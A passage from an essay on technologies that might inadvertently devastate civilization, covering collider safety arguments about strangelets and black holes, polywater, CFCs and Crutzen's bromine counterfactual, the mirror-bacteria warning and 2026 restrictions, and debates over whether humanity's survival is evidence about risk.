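This argument also has a loophole, which Jaffe and colleagues discussed after corresponding with Wagner and Kent. If a strangelet lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, one made in space would decay before any star swept it up. One made at RHIC would still have time to stop in the surrounding material and begin to grow. The evidence from the Moon avoids this loophole, because a strangelet that started out slow would have as long to react there as at Brookhaven. But that evidence fails if strangelets emerge only in the middle of the collision.

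Neither limit holds if both assumptions are made at once. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit in this worst case. But they argued that the assumptions were contrived, that a lifetime of a ten-millionth of a second was near the top of their estimates, and that getting around a limit does not make strangelets easier to produce. The last point is correct, but it means that the safety case ultimately depended on the theory of quarks, which the cosmic-ray argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Kent recalls telling colleagues in 2000 that the risk assessments had major flaws.

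Dar and colleagues themselves also raised the possibility that strangelets might stop growing at about the mass of the Earth, in which case every star could have a strange core that nobody would notice. They answered that the forces between quarks would have to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹ for growth to stop at that point. They had asked whether they could exclude the danger "beyond the shadow of a doubt", and concluded that it was excluded "beyond reasonable doubt".

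RHIC's own results later strengthened the theoretical case. Ellis and colleagues report that the mixture of particles it produced fit a thermal model with a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees, and showed no sign of distillation, a process that some theorists had thought might concentrate strange quarks. The same model also described RHIC's collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. This supported the assumption that iron on the Moon was a fair substitute for gold.

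The LHC's higher energy weakened the cosmic-ray argument for safety but strengthened the argument from the furnace model. Its lead nuclei have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold nuclei, and Dar and colleagues calculated that requiring cosmic rays to match this energy would weaken their limit by a factor of about 53,000, from 500 million years to less than 10,000. The furnace model implies that strangelets become rarer as the energy rises, because the nucleons they need are spread more thinly. Ellis and colleagues estimated a chance of about 10⁻¹³ that the heat of the collisions would produce even one ordinary nucleus of ten nucleons during the LHC's entire program. A strangelet of that size should be even less likely.

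### Black holes that do not evaporate

In 1999, black holes seemed the easiest fear about colliders to dismiss. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that even if all the energy of a gold collision were squeezed into the smallest region they could justify, gravity there would have only about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form a black hole. They said it was pointless to refine such a tiny number.

The calculation's safety margin of 22 orders of magnitude depended on the assumption that gravity behaves at very short distances as it does at longer ones. Many physicists soon stopped taking this for granted. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes at colliders. If space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed, gravity could become far stronger at close range, and the LHC might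 then have enough energy to make black holes. Nobody has shown that such dimensions exist.

A black hole made by the LHC would be smaller than a proton and should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and evaporate. No experiment has been sensitive enough to confirm this directly, and his original derivation used some questionable steps, though later derivations avoid them. A more general argument also implies that the black hole would decay, because colliding particles can make one only if quantum theory also allows it to turn back into particles.

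Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, considered what would happen if a collider produced a stable black hole. To endanger the Earth, the black hole would also have to be electrically neutral, move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, and grow quickly enough to do harm before the Sun dies.

If colliders could make black holes, cosmic rays would have made them too. Most would start with an electric charge, since they would form from charged quarks, and electrical forces would slow them as they passed through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop even those well above 100 TeV, so both would have collected large numbers of them over billions of years. Because both have survived, a dangerous black hole would have to be neutral.

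A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. One created by a cosmic ray would travel at nearly the speed of light, and slowing it down would take about 3 million kilometers of rock as dense as the Earth, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. It would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival is not evidence that such black holes are harmless. Protons in the LHC collide with equal and opposite momentum, so although most black holes created there would still escape into space, a few might emerge below the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometers per second and stay.

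This is the same gap that weakened the evidence from the Moon. It is less likely to arise, though, because a black hole would lose its charge by a quantum process closely related to Hawking's radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which only one of these processes could occur, but they analyzed the possibility anyway.

### How long the Earth would last

A trapped black hole would grow at a rate of roughly

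π*r*² × density × speed

where *r* is the distance from which it can capture matter, and the speed is its own speed through the material or, later, the speed at which material flows in. At first it would have to tear individual nuclei away from the atoms around them. Once its reach exceeded the size of an atom, matter would flow toward it like a fluid. Giddings and Mangano chose the fastest growth they could justify at each stage.

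How fast a microscopic black hole would grow inside the Earth depends on the number of dimensions. If space and time have eight or more in total, gravity weakens to its ordinary strength while the black hole is still microscopic, and growth takes on the order of a hundred billion years. With seven dimensions, it takes from about 6 billion to more than 80 billion years. With six, the black hole could consume the Earth within tens of thousands of years, and in one special arrangement of five, within a few hundred thousand years. Theory alone could not show that growth would be too slow to matter in the last two cases.

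So Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into the size of the Earth. A neutral black hole that would need 3 million kilometers of rock to slow down needs only about 1.5 kilometers at the center of a white dwarf, though it travels farther before stopping completely. Cosmic rays would make such black holes at the star's surface, the star would trap them, and they would consume it from within.

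For this part of the argument, they instead assumed that black holes grow as slowly as is plausible. A white dwarf that captured a black hole would then last a few thousand years in six dimensions and at most 80 million years in seven. They also assumed that the highest-energy cosmic rays were all iron, which would produce fewer black holes. A suitable white dwarf would still trap more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

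Only some white dwarfs can serve as evidence, because a strong magnetic field makes incoming cosmic rays radiate away much of their energy before they arrive, and a light star may not be dense enough to stop the heaviest black holes. Giddings and Mangano listed eight stars with suitable masses and weak fields, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. In the cases that matter, a black hole would take about 19,000 times as long to consume the Earth as to consume a white dwarf.

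Both calculations depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong form to the familiar one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometers, black holes would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometers, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers still see. The two ranges overlap, so no value leaves the Earth in danger.

Neutron stars provide a further check because they are so dense that a black hole would slow down within a tenth of a millimeter. But their magnetic fields are usually strong enough to interfere with incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays can strike the companion, and neutral black holes created there would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field.

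Giddings and Mangano found no sign that radiation from matter falling into a black hole would push other matter away, limiting the black hole's growth and so protecting white dwarfs. Such a limit would be even more likely to slow growth inside the Earth, and a swarm of radiating black holes would disturb the way white dwarfs cool. In 2008 the physicist Rainer Plaga proposed a different danger, from black holes that evaporate slowly and give off harmful radiation while they absorb matter. Giddings and Mangano replied that his scenario was inconsistent.

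### A candidate or an illustration

Bostrom calls the calculated chance of these disasters "completely negligible", but cautions that the analysis could be flawed. The history of these safety arguments gives that caveat some support. Physicists found a gap in the evidence from the Moon only when they considered how fast strangelets would move, and within a few years new theories overturned a seemingly overwhelming argument about black holes.

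In both cases, other evidence remained when one argument failed. A type-0 vulnerability also has to cause devastation by default, so the machine's total risk would have to be close to 1. For strangelets at RHIC, even the weaker of the two ten-year supernova limits that assume rapid destruction, 1 in 50 million, would have to be too low by a factor of tens of millions, and the quark theory would have to be wrong as well. For black holes at the LHC, several well-tested principles of physics and the astronomical evidence would all have to be wrong. RHIC and the LHC are useful illustrations of a type-0 vulnerability, but there is no good reason to think that either was one.

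A more powerful collider would need a new analysis. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider rises with the square of the collider's energy, and the number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly with the square of that energy. The number of matching natural collisions therefore falls with roughly the fourth power of the collider's energy. If a 100 TeV machine made as many collisions as the LHC, cosmic rays would have reproduced its program on Earth only about 40 times, compared with 100,000 times for the LHC, though they would still have done so more than 10²⁷ times on the stars of the visible universe.

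The limit on vacuum decay would easily cover a 100 TeV collider, and the furnace model suggests strangelets would be rarer there than at the LHC. The white dwarf argument would be weaker. In six dimensions, doubling a black hole's mass from 7 to 14 TeV already makes it about ten times harder to stop, and the heaviest ones from this collider would probably pass through a white dwarf. Physicists would then have to rely on neutron stars or find another argument.

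## Self-spreading and delayed hazards in chemistry and biology

On Nielsen's magnesium planet, one intense spark could burn through the sand's oxide coat and set the whole surface alight. Anyone living there would think it absurd that the ground could burn until they learned a great deal of chemistry, and then they could easily light it.

Nielsen admits that he has made only a few basic checks of this scenario, but the reaction behind it is real:

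2 Mg + CO₂ → 2 MgO + C

Chemistry teachers show that magnesium burns in carbon dioxide by igniting it inside a block of dry ice. A kilogram of magnesium releases about 17 megajoules this way, roughly as much as a kilogram of firewood burning in air.

The fire is easy to start because the sand already holds the energy. A spark only has to heat one patch enough to get through the oxide, and that patch then heats the sand next to it. If each burning grain ignites more than one other on average, the fire grows, however small the spark. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition were looking for a similar runaway reaction, and found that air loses heat too quickly to sustain one.

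The oxide coat also helps to hide the danger. Sand just below its ignition temperature does not burn at all, so a thousand cautious experiments might give no warning. There is also no ash or scorched ground from earlier fires. Nielsen says that fire on Earth is easier to deal with because people have fire-retardant materials, firefighters and laws. Past fires on Earth also help because recently burned ground has little left to burn, whereas the magnesium planet still has all its fuel.

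The example's weak point is that its trigger could occur naturally. Magnesium powder can ignite in pure carbon dioxide if it is hot enough, so lightning or a meteorite would probably have lit the sand at some point over millions of years. A hazard can stay both easy to trigger and unsuspected only if the trigger almost never occurs in nature but is simple to produce in a laboratory. Nielsen thinks such combinations are plausible in general, because people who understand a subject can search for arrangements that are unlikely to arise by chance.

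### Polywater

In the 1960s, some chemists believed they had found a rare form of water. Nikolai Fedyakin, in the Soviet city of Kostroma, noticed that water vapor condensing in very narrow glass tubes produced a strange liquid. Boris Deryagin, a leading chemist in Moscow, took up the work, and his group reported that the liquid was about 40 per cent denser than water and far more viscous, boiled well above 100°C, and stayed unfrozen far below zero. In June 1969, Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues published its infrared spectrum in *Science*. The spectrum looked nothing like ordinary water's, so they proposed that the molecules had linked into a polymer, which they called polywater.

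If polywater were more stable than ordinary water, a small amount might convert any water it touched, as ice-nine does in Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*. Wilczek later compared strangelets to ice-nine. In a letter published in *Nature* in October 1969, F. J. Donahoe of Wilkes College in Pennsylvania called polywater "the most dangerous material on earth". He feared that once seeds of it got into the soil, nobody could stop the conversion. He wanted researchers to handle it like a deadly virus until someone found a natural process that broke it down. Other scientists answered that water had been in contact with quartz and similar minerals for as long as the Earth had had oceans.

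Polywater did not exist. Laboratories could make only tiny droplets, which were hard to analyze, but Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Laboratories found large amounts of sodium and other impurities in them. Rousseau then collected his own sweat after playing handball and showed that its infrared spectrum closely resembled polywater's. By 1973 Deryagin had accepted that impurities explained the liquid's properties.

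Donahoe's reasoning was sound if the published measurements were right. He did not know how likely a disaster was, but the loss would have been total, and disposing of a few droplets carefully took little effort. A complete halt to the research would have been harder to justify, because the experiments that raised his concern also showed that it was unfounded. If every laboratory had destroyed its samples in 1969, people might still consider polywater a possible threat to the world.

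The episode is a warning about false alarms, because a mistake about impurities suggested a danger that did not exist. In the Castle Bravo test, a mistake about lithium hid a real danger. In both cases, competent scientists had published or relied on the error in good faith.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) caused global damage, and for decades nobody suspected them. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed them in 1928 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could kill people when they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, which Midgley demonstrated to an audience of chemists in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

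CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out. This makes them safe in a kitchen, but it also lets them drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ozone shields the surface from much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. At that height, the same ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

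ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. But the cycle makes no new chlorine. The damage therefore depends on how much people have released, and one leaking refrigerator could never have destroyed the ozone layer. This differs from the magnesium planet, which a single spark might burn.

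Scientists could measure CFCs in the air before they understood the danger. On a voyage to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, the British scientist James Lovelock detected one of these gases wherever he took samples. He and his colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 1973 that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard". In 1974, 46 years after CFCs were invented, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, described the chlorine cycle through which they threatened ozone.

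Even then, scientists expected a slow and modest loss. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. The forecasts had not included reactions on the icy clouds that form in the polar winter. Most of the chlorine is normally bound in compounds that do not harm ozone, but on the surface of these clouds the compounds react with each other and release it. As at Castle Bravo, the experts had understood the main process but missed an important reaction.

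In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to a phase-out of CFCs. Bostrom cites it as a successful response to a global problem and contrasts it with the effort against global warming.

### Crutzen's bromine world

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that ozone loss could have been much worse with bromine in place of chlorine. Atom for atom, he said, bromine is almost 100 times as dangerous to ozone. Its compounds in the stratosphere break up more easily, which leaves much more of the bromine in a form that attacks ozone, even without polar clouds.

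Crutzen asked what would have happened if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He thought that in the 1970s the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Since nobody before 1974 had considered what industrial chlorine or bromine might do to the atmosphere, he concluded that mankind had been "extremely lucky".

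The counterfactual is realistic in that industry did make similar bromine compounds, the halons used in fire extinguishers, though in much smaller quantities. It is less clear whether using bromine would have devastated civilization. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world that never regulated CFCs and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. In Crutzen's world, severe losses would have come within about a century of Midgley's invention, and probably far sooner. More ultraviolet light would harm crops, plankton, eyes and skin, but a billion deaths or a halved world economy would require a collapse in farming that Crutzen did not try to demonstrate.

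If the damage had been that bad, the danger would have been type-0 until someone discovered it and type-2b afterwards, because manufacturers and consumers would still have had reasons to continue. But a catastrophe that happened should be classified by when it became unavoidable. Suppose chemists had noticed the danger in 1972. If the world had already released a fatal amount of bromine by 1965, no treaty could have helped, and the catastrophe would be type-0. If it had still been avoidable until 1985, governments would have had thirteen years to agree on a ban, which is how long it took in reality to get from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol. If they had failed to prevent the catastrophe in that time, it would be type-2b.

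On this test, a short delay in noticing the harm can matter a great deal. If use of a long-lived gas doubles every seven years, a seven-year delay roughly doubles the total amount released. CFCs were neither type-0 nor type-2b, because the harm they caused stayed far below Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

Bostrom also uses CFCs in a counterfactual about climate. He concedes that complex life might never have evolved on a planet with a climate as sensitive as the one in his "worse global warming" example. Carbon dioxide reached about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian, compared with about 410 when he wrote. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, but they don't occur naturally in significant amounts, so we can't infer from the Earth's history what a large quantity would do. Bostrom therefore suggests imagining that CFCs had been useful on a far greater scale, with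 dramatic and delayed effects on the climate.

He offers this as a variant of his type-2b example, but a delay in discovering the warming effect could make it type-0. In reality, the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan calculated the warming effect of CFCs in 1975, almost half a century after their invention. If the world had already released enough by then to make devastation certain, better coordination could not have prevented it.

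### Mirror-image molecules

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. Enzymes and immune receptors work by fitting the shapes of other molecules, so they often fail on mirror images of those molecules. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot metabolize it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

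Mirror-image molecules are useful for the same reason. The body breaks them down slowly and the immune system largely ignores them, so they can make long-lasting drugs. The molecules do not copy themselves, and nobody is proposing to ban them.

A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which every such molecule was reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all these molecules would have to be reversed at once. No one has made one, but for several years some synthetic biologists wanted to, out of curiosity and because such cells might be able to manufacture mirror-image drugs.

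In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). The paper warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The scientists wrote that they could not rule this out, but they did not predict it. They also wrote that their analysis was uncertain and that most of them had been skeptical at first.

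### How a mirror bacterium might spread

Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and through the linings of the mouth, gut and lungs, and in a healthy person the immune system clears them. It has to recognize them first, and much of that recognition depends on the chirality of their molecules. Experiments show that the body has trouble cutting mirror-image proteins into the fragments that immune cells use to alert each other, and that these proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies.

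If the immune system failed to clear mirror bacteria and they found enough to eat, they could multiply inside the body until they did serious or fatal damage. Most germs need special adaptations to infect a particular host. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria might not, so they fear one strain could infect people, livestock and crops. The immune systems of plants and invertebrates are less well understood, but seem to have similar weaknesses.

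Outside the body, viruses called bacteriophages, or phages, kill huge numbers of bacteria. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38 scientists, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was completely certain mirror bacteria would resist normal phages. A phage has to attach to a bacterium and use its machinery to reproduce, and it could do neither with a mirror bacterium. Larger microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest mirror ones, and most of the antibiotics competing microbes produce might have no effect on them.

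Mirror bacteria would also have a serious handicap, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. They would have to rely mainly on nutrients without handedness, but Adamala and colleagues judge that many environments, including the inside of possible hosts, contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow.

Mirror bacteria would spread in the wild if they gained more from having few enemies than they lost from having less food. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary bacteria in a patch of soil double every day and viruses and predators then kill half of them, so the population stays level. Mirror bacteria that grew by only 50 per cent a day and then lost 10 per cent would still increase by 35 per cent a day, or about 8,000-fold in a month. If poor food cut their growth to 5 per cent a day, they would die out.

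Adamala and colleagues do not think containment would make mirror bacteria safe to create. Scientists could design the bacteria to need a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and even high-security laboratories have accidents. Mirror-image antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could protect all the world's soils, oceans and wild species with them.

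### Disputes over severity and feasibility

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist and one of the critics in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, expects mirror bacteria to be at a competitive disadvantage and thinks it is too early to raise such an alarm. His argument is strongest for soil and seawater, where mirror bacteria would have to compete for food with well-adapted natural ones. It is weaker for the inside of an animal, where a healthy immune system keeps most competitors out.

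Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image biological systems at Westlake University in Hangzhou, supports a cautious approach. But he told Chemistry World, in *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*, that he did not think anyone could synthesize a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Kate Adamala, the *Science* article's lead author, says building one would take a great deal of work but would not depend on a scientific breakthrough that might never come.

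In 2024 Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. There are some reasons to think it could come sooner. The Straits Times reports that in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota built a synthetic cell from nonliving components, and that the cell could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not fully alive, and it was not a mirror cell. The newspaper also cites an argument by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the time considerably.

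Researchers can safely test parts of the case for danger by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce. But they cannot find out whether a mirror bacterium would spread in the wild without making one, so the most informative experiment is also the most dangerous. The people who raised the alarm about polywater also wanted evidence of safety before anyone went further, but a chemical analysis of existing droplets was enough to provide it.

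The unequal stakes therefore matter more than the exact odds. Ellington could well be right that mirror bacteria would be feeble, but Adamala and colleagues argue that they would have few benefits even then, because chemists can make the useful molecules by other means. Society would lose little by forgoing mirror bacteria if the fear is mistaken.

### Restrictions in late 2026

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody should permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also recommended preventing the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and considering whether to monitor sales of some mirror-image ingredients. They proposed no new limits on mirror-image drugs, or on most research into synthetic cells.

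In a brief on mirror life published on March 9, 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before the technology becomes possible. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has gone further and called for a precautionary global moratorium.

The strictest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. A footnote adds creating mirror organisms to this category. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance on carrying out the policy.

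The policy has large gaps. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and it does not restrict most purely computational work. Stopping such research by everyone in the United States would require further legislation, and there is no binding global ban.

Scientists discussed where to draw the line at a meeting in Singapore on September 28 and 29, 2026, but they have not agreed. The steps toward a mirror bacterium overlap with research on useful drugs and ordinary synthetic cells. The organizers from the National University of Singapore suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a cell that can reproduce.

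The American policy also shows how hard it is to write a rule against hidden risks. It covers mirror organisms by name because someone had already identified the danger. For other research, the main test of potential danger is whether relevant experts would expect a more than trivial chance of harm. This excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. A type-0 experiment would probably pass the test, because experts would mistakenly be confident that it was safe.

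### A type-0 hazard caught in time?

Before the warning, mirror life was developing as one would expect of a type-0 technology. Adamala and Glass recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they started working toward a mirror cell around 2018. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were among the ideas they favored, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant for synthetic mirror cells that year, McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

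These were responsible people, and ethicists were involved. A few earlier writers had raised the dangers of mirror life, but nobody had analyzed them thoroughly, and the usual process of choosing and funding research did not stop the work. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* notes the technical report's warning that well-intentioned research would probably have led to mirror life if nobody had raised serious concerns.

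Rivalry played little part in the research. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* points out that no state had staked its position on being first and no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability. A coordinated world with the same beliefs would probably have funded the same research, so the case meets Bostrom's criterion for type-0 better than a wartime nuclear test does.

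The condition it may fail is "default outcome". Creating a mirror bacterium in a sealed laboratory would not devastate anything unless it escaped. But once the technology was in ordinary use, many laboratories would handle such bacteria for many years. If 20 laboratories each had a 0.5 per cent chance of a release every year, the chance of at least one release in 30 years would be

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

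These figures are invented, and a release would matter only if the bacteria could survive and spread. If they could, devastation would be close to the default outcome, even though every laboratory was fairly careful.

Mirror life was therefore probably a type-0 vulnerability in 2019, if the pessimistic view of its biology is correct. That is very uncertain, and it should not be tested by experiment. Mirror life is still a stronger candidate than atmospheric ignition or strangelets, because the best available analysis found a serious danger that earlier reviewers had missed, while the best analyses of the other two found almost no danger.

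The problem was hard to see, even though scientists found it themselves. Finding it took an unusual collaboration between synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and specialists in several other fields, which an ordinary grant review would not have assembled. The researchers also had at least a decade to spare, while physicists about to switch on a new machine would not.

The warning changed the type of vulnerability that mirror bacteria represent. Anyone who tried to create one now would know about the danger or have ignored a prominent warning, so a disaster would be hard to call inadvertent in Bostrom's sense. John Glass, Adamala's co-author, told Noema that he could imagine a future drug company promising to keep its mirror organisms contained. If competition for profit led the company to go ahead, the case would be closer to type-2a, because a powerful actor would be knowingly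 imposing a risk on everyone else.

Deliberate misuse would make mirror bacteria a type-1 vulnerability. Adamala and colleagues warn that once a contained mirror bacterium existed, others could remove its safeguards or copy the methods used to create it. A single release might then be enough to devastate civilization, as in Bostrom's example of a small team with a biological agent that can kill billions. Cost and difficulty currently prevent nearly everyone from making mirror bacteria, though each advance toward making synthetic cells routine could weaken that protection. But the geneticist George Church, another of the 38 scientists behind the warning, told Harvard Magazine that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work.

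## What survival so far shows

People have invented a huge number of things, and none of them has devastated civilization. If inventions that did so were common, someone would probably have made one by now. How reassuring this is depends on whether future inventions resemble past ones. Some philosophers also think the argument fails completely for disasters that would leave nobody alive to notice.

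### Counting safe draws

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, now known as the rule of succession. Suppose every ball has the same unknown chance of being black, and that before the first draw, every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After *n* safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

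and the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is

*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Nobody knows how many inventions to count, but suppose there have been 10,000, none of them a black ball. Under Laplace's rule, the next invention then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one. The chance of at least one black ball is about 1 per cent over the next hundred inventions and about 50 per cent over the next 10,000. Under this rule, a civilization that doubles its stock of inventions always has a roughly even chance of drawing a black ball along the way, however many inventions it has already survived.

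This result comes largely from the starting assumption, which gives almost no weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of this at the start, and that Laplace's assumption applies otherwise. After 10,000 safe draws, the chance that there are no black balls rises to about 99.99 per cent. The chance of drawing one in the next 10,000 falls to about 1 in 20,000, roughly 10,000 times lower than the first calculation gave for the same record.

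The number of safe draws is also uncertain because some harm takes a long time to appear. Chlorofluorocarbons seemed safe for 46 years, so an invention from last year hardly counts as a safe draw yet.

### Draws from a different part of the urn

Both calculations assume that future inventions will be like past ones. Bostrom suggests that an urn shaped like a long tube would be more realistic, because people can reach some technologies only after they have others. For example, a society is unlikely to use both jet planes and flint axes. The inventions that worry him most, those that create unprecedented conditions, may also need to be counted separately.

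Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 past inventions created conditions new to the Earth, and 10 of the next 1,000 will. If all inventions count equally, Laplace's rule gives about a 9 per cent chance of a black ball in the next 1,000. If the inventions that create new conditions are counted separately, the chance is about 32 per cent for those ten alone. For the first invention of a completely new kind, the rule gives 50 per cent, which reflects only a lack of evidence.

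Counting past experiments that ended safely is a poor way to judge a particular experiment when there is a good theory of what might go wrong. The physicists at Los Alamos had no earlier nuclear explosions to count, but they could assess whether one would ignite the atmosphere by calculating how quickly hot air loses energy.

### Records that only survivors can see

If 999 of every 1,000 civilizations destroyed themselves with some invention that left no survivors, the remaining one would find no such catastrophe in its own history. Surviving civilizations would find the same if only one in 1,000 destroyed itself. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can observe the evidence.

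Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival over billions of years does not seem to rule out even the possibility that vacuum decay typically sterilizes a region of space every 10,000 years, because we might just live in a very lucky region.

People have applied the same reasoning to more recent dangers. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, describes a version about the Cold War. Even if nuclear war wiped out humanity in 99 per cent of possible worlds, anyone asking how dangerous the Cold War was would have to live in one of the others. On this argument, our survival is not evidence that the danger was small.

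In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to measure the bias. They focused on natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes but also applied their conclusion to physics experiments. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could observe because they would have prevented observers from existing.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability *P* of happening in some past period, and humanity has probability *Q* of surviving it. Given that humanity exists today, the chance that the catastrophe happened is

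*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in any million years, and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. If nothing else threatens humanity, it has a 55 per cent chance of surviving the period, including a 5 per cent chance of surviving an eruption, so only 1 in 11 surviving populations would find an eruption in that period of their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history.

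The bias grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so they think historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone. They criticize Hut and Rees's argument about vacuum decay and the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider on these grounds.

### Is survival itself evidence?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out half the evidence. If deadly eruptions are frequent, any survivors will probably have seen unusually few of them, but probably no one will survive. Our survival is therefore evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a good guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

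Suppose each eruption on a planet had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the planet's geological record shows one eruption in 11 million years. The true chance of an eruption in any given million years might be 1 in 2, as in the example above, or 1 in 11.

- Among planets with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
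- But a planet is about 281 times as likely to have survivors if the chance is 1 in 11. It has a 39 per cent chance of lasting 11 million years, compared with 0.14 per cent.

Together, the evidence favors the lower rate by a factor of 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72.

Researchers disagree about whether our own survival counts as evidence of how high the risk has been. Ćirković and colleagues take survival as given and ask what else the record shows. Thomas replies that survival is a fact about the world like any other, and that it counts as evidence because a high risk would have made it unlikely. Thomas holds that this is true even though we could not have observed our own failure to survive.

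He illustrates this with a fishing net. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she learns nothing about small fish from failing to catch any. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Our existence is like the second net, because it too depends on the thing we want to know.

Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth but would have existed whatever happened here. She could have found a dead planet, so nobody would object that a selection effect undermines her conclusion, based on the Earth's long survival, that deadly eruptions are rare. A human called Jack has the same information about the Earth and knows only one thing she does not, that he is Jack, which is not evidence about volcanoes.

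*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the EA Forum, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and, if they survive, plays a second round. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Yet someone who thinks surviving the first round is uninformative should be happy to switch.

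According to the post, the shadow argument can still work if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and if people reason as though they were random members of a narrow group, made up only of observers at the same point in their planet's history. Philosophers call such a group a reference class.

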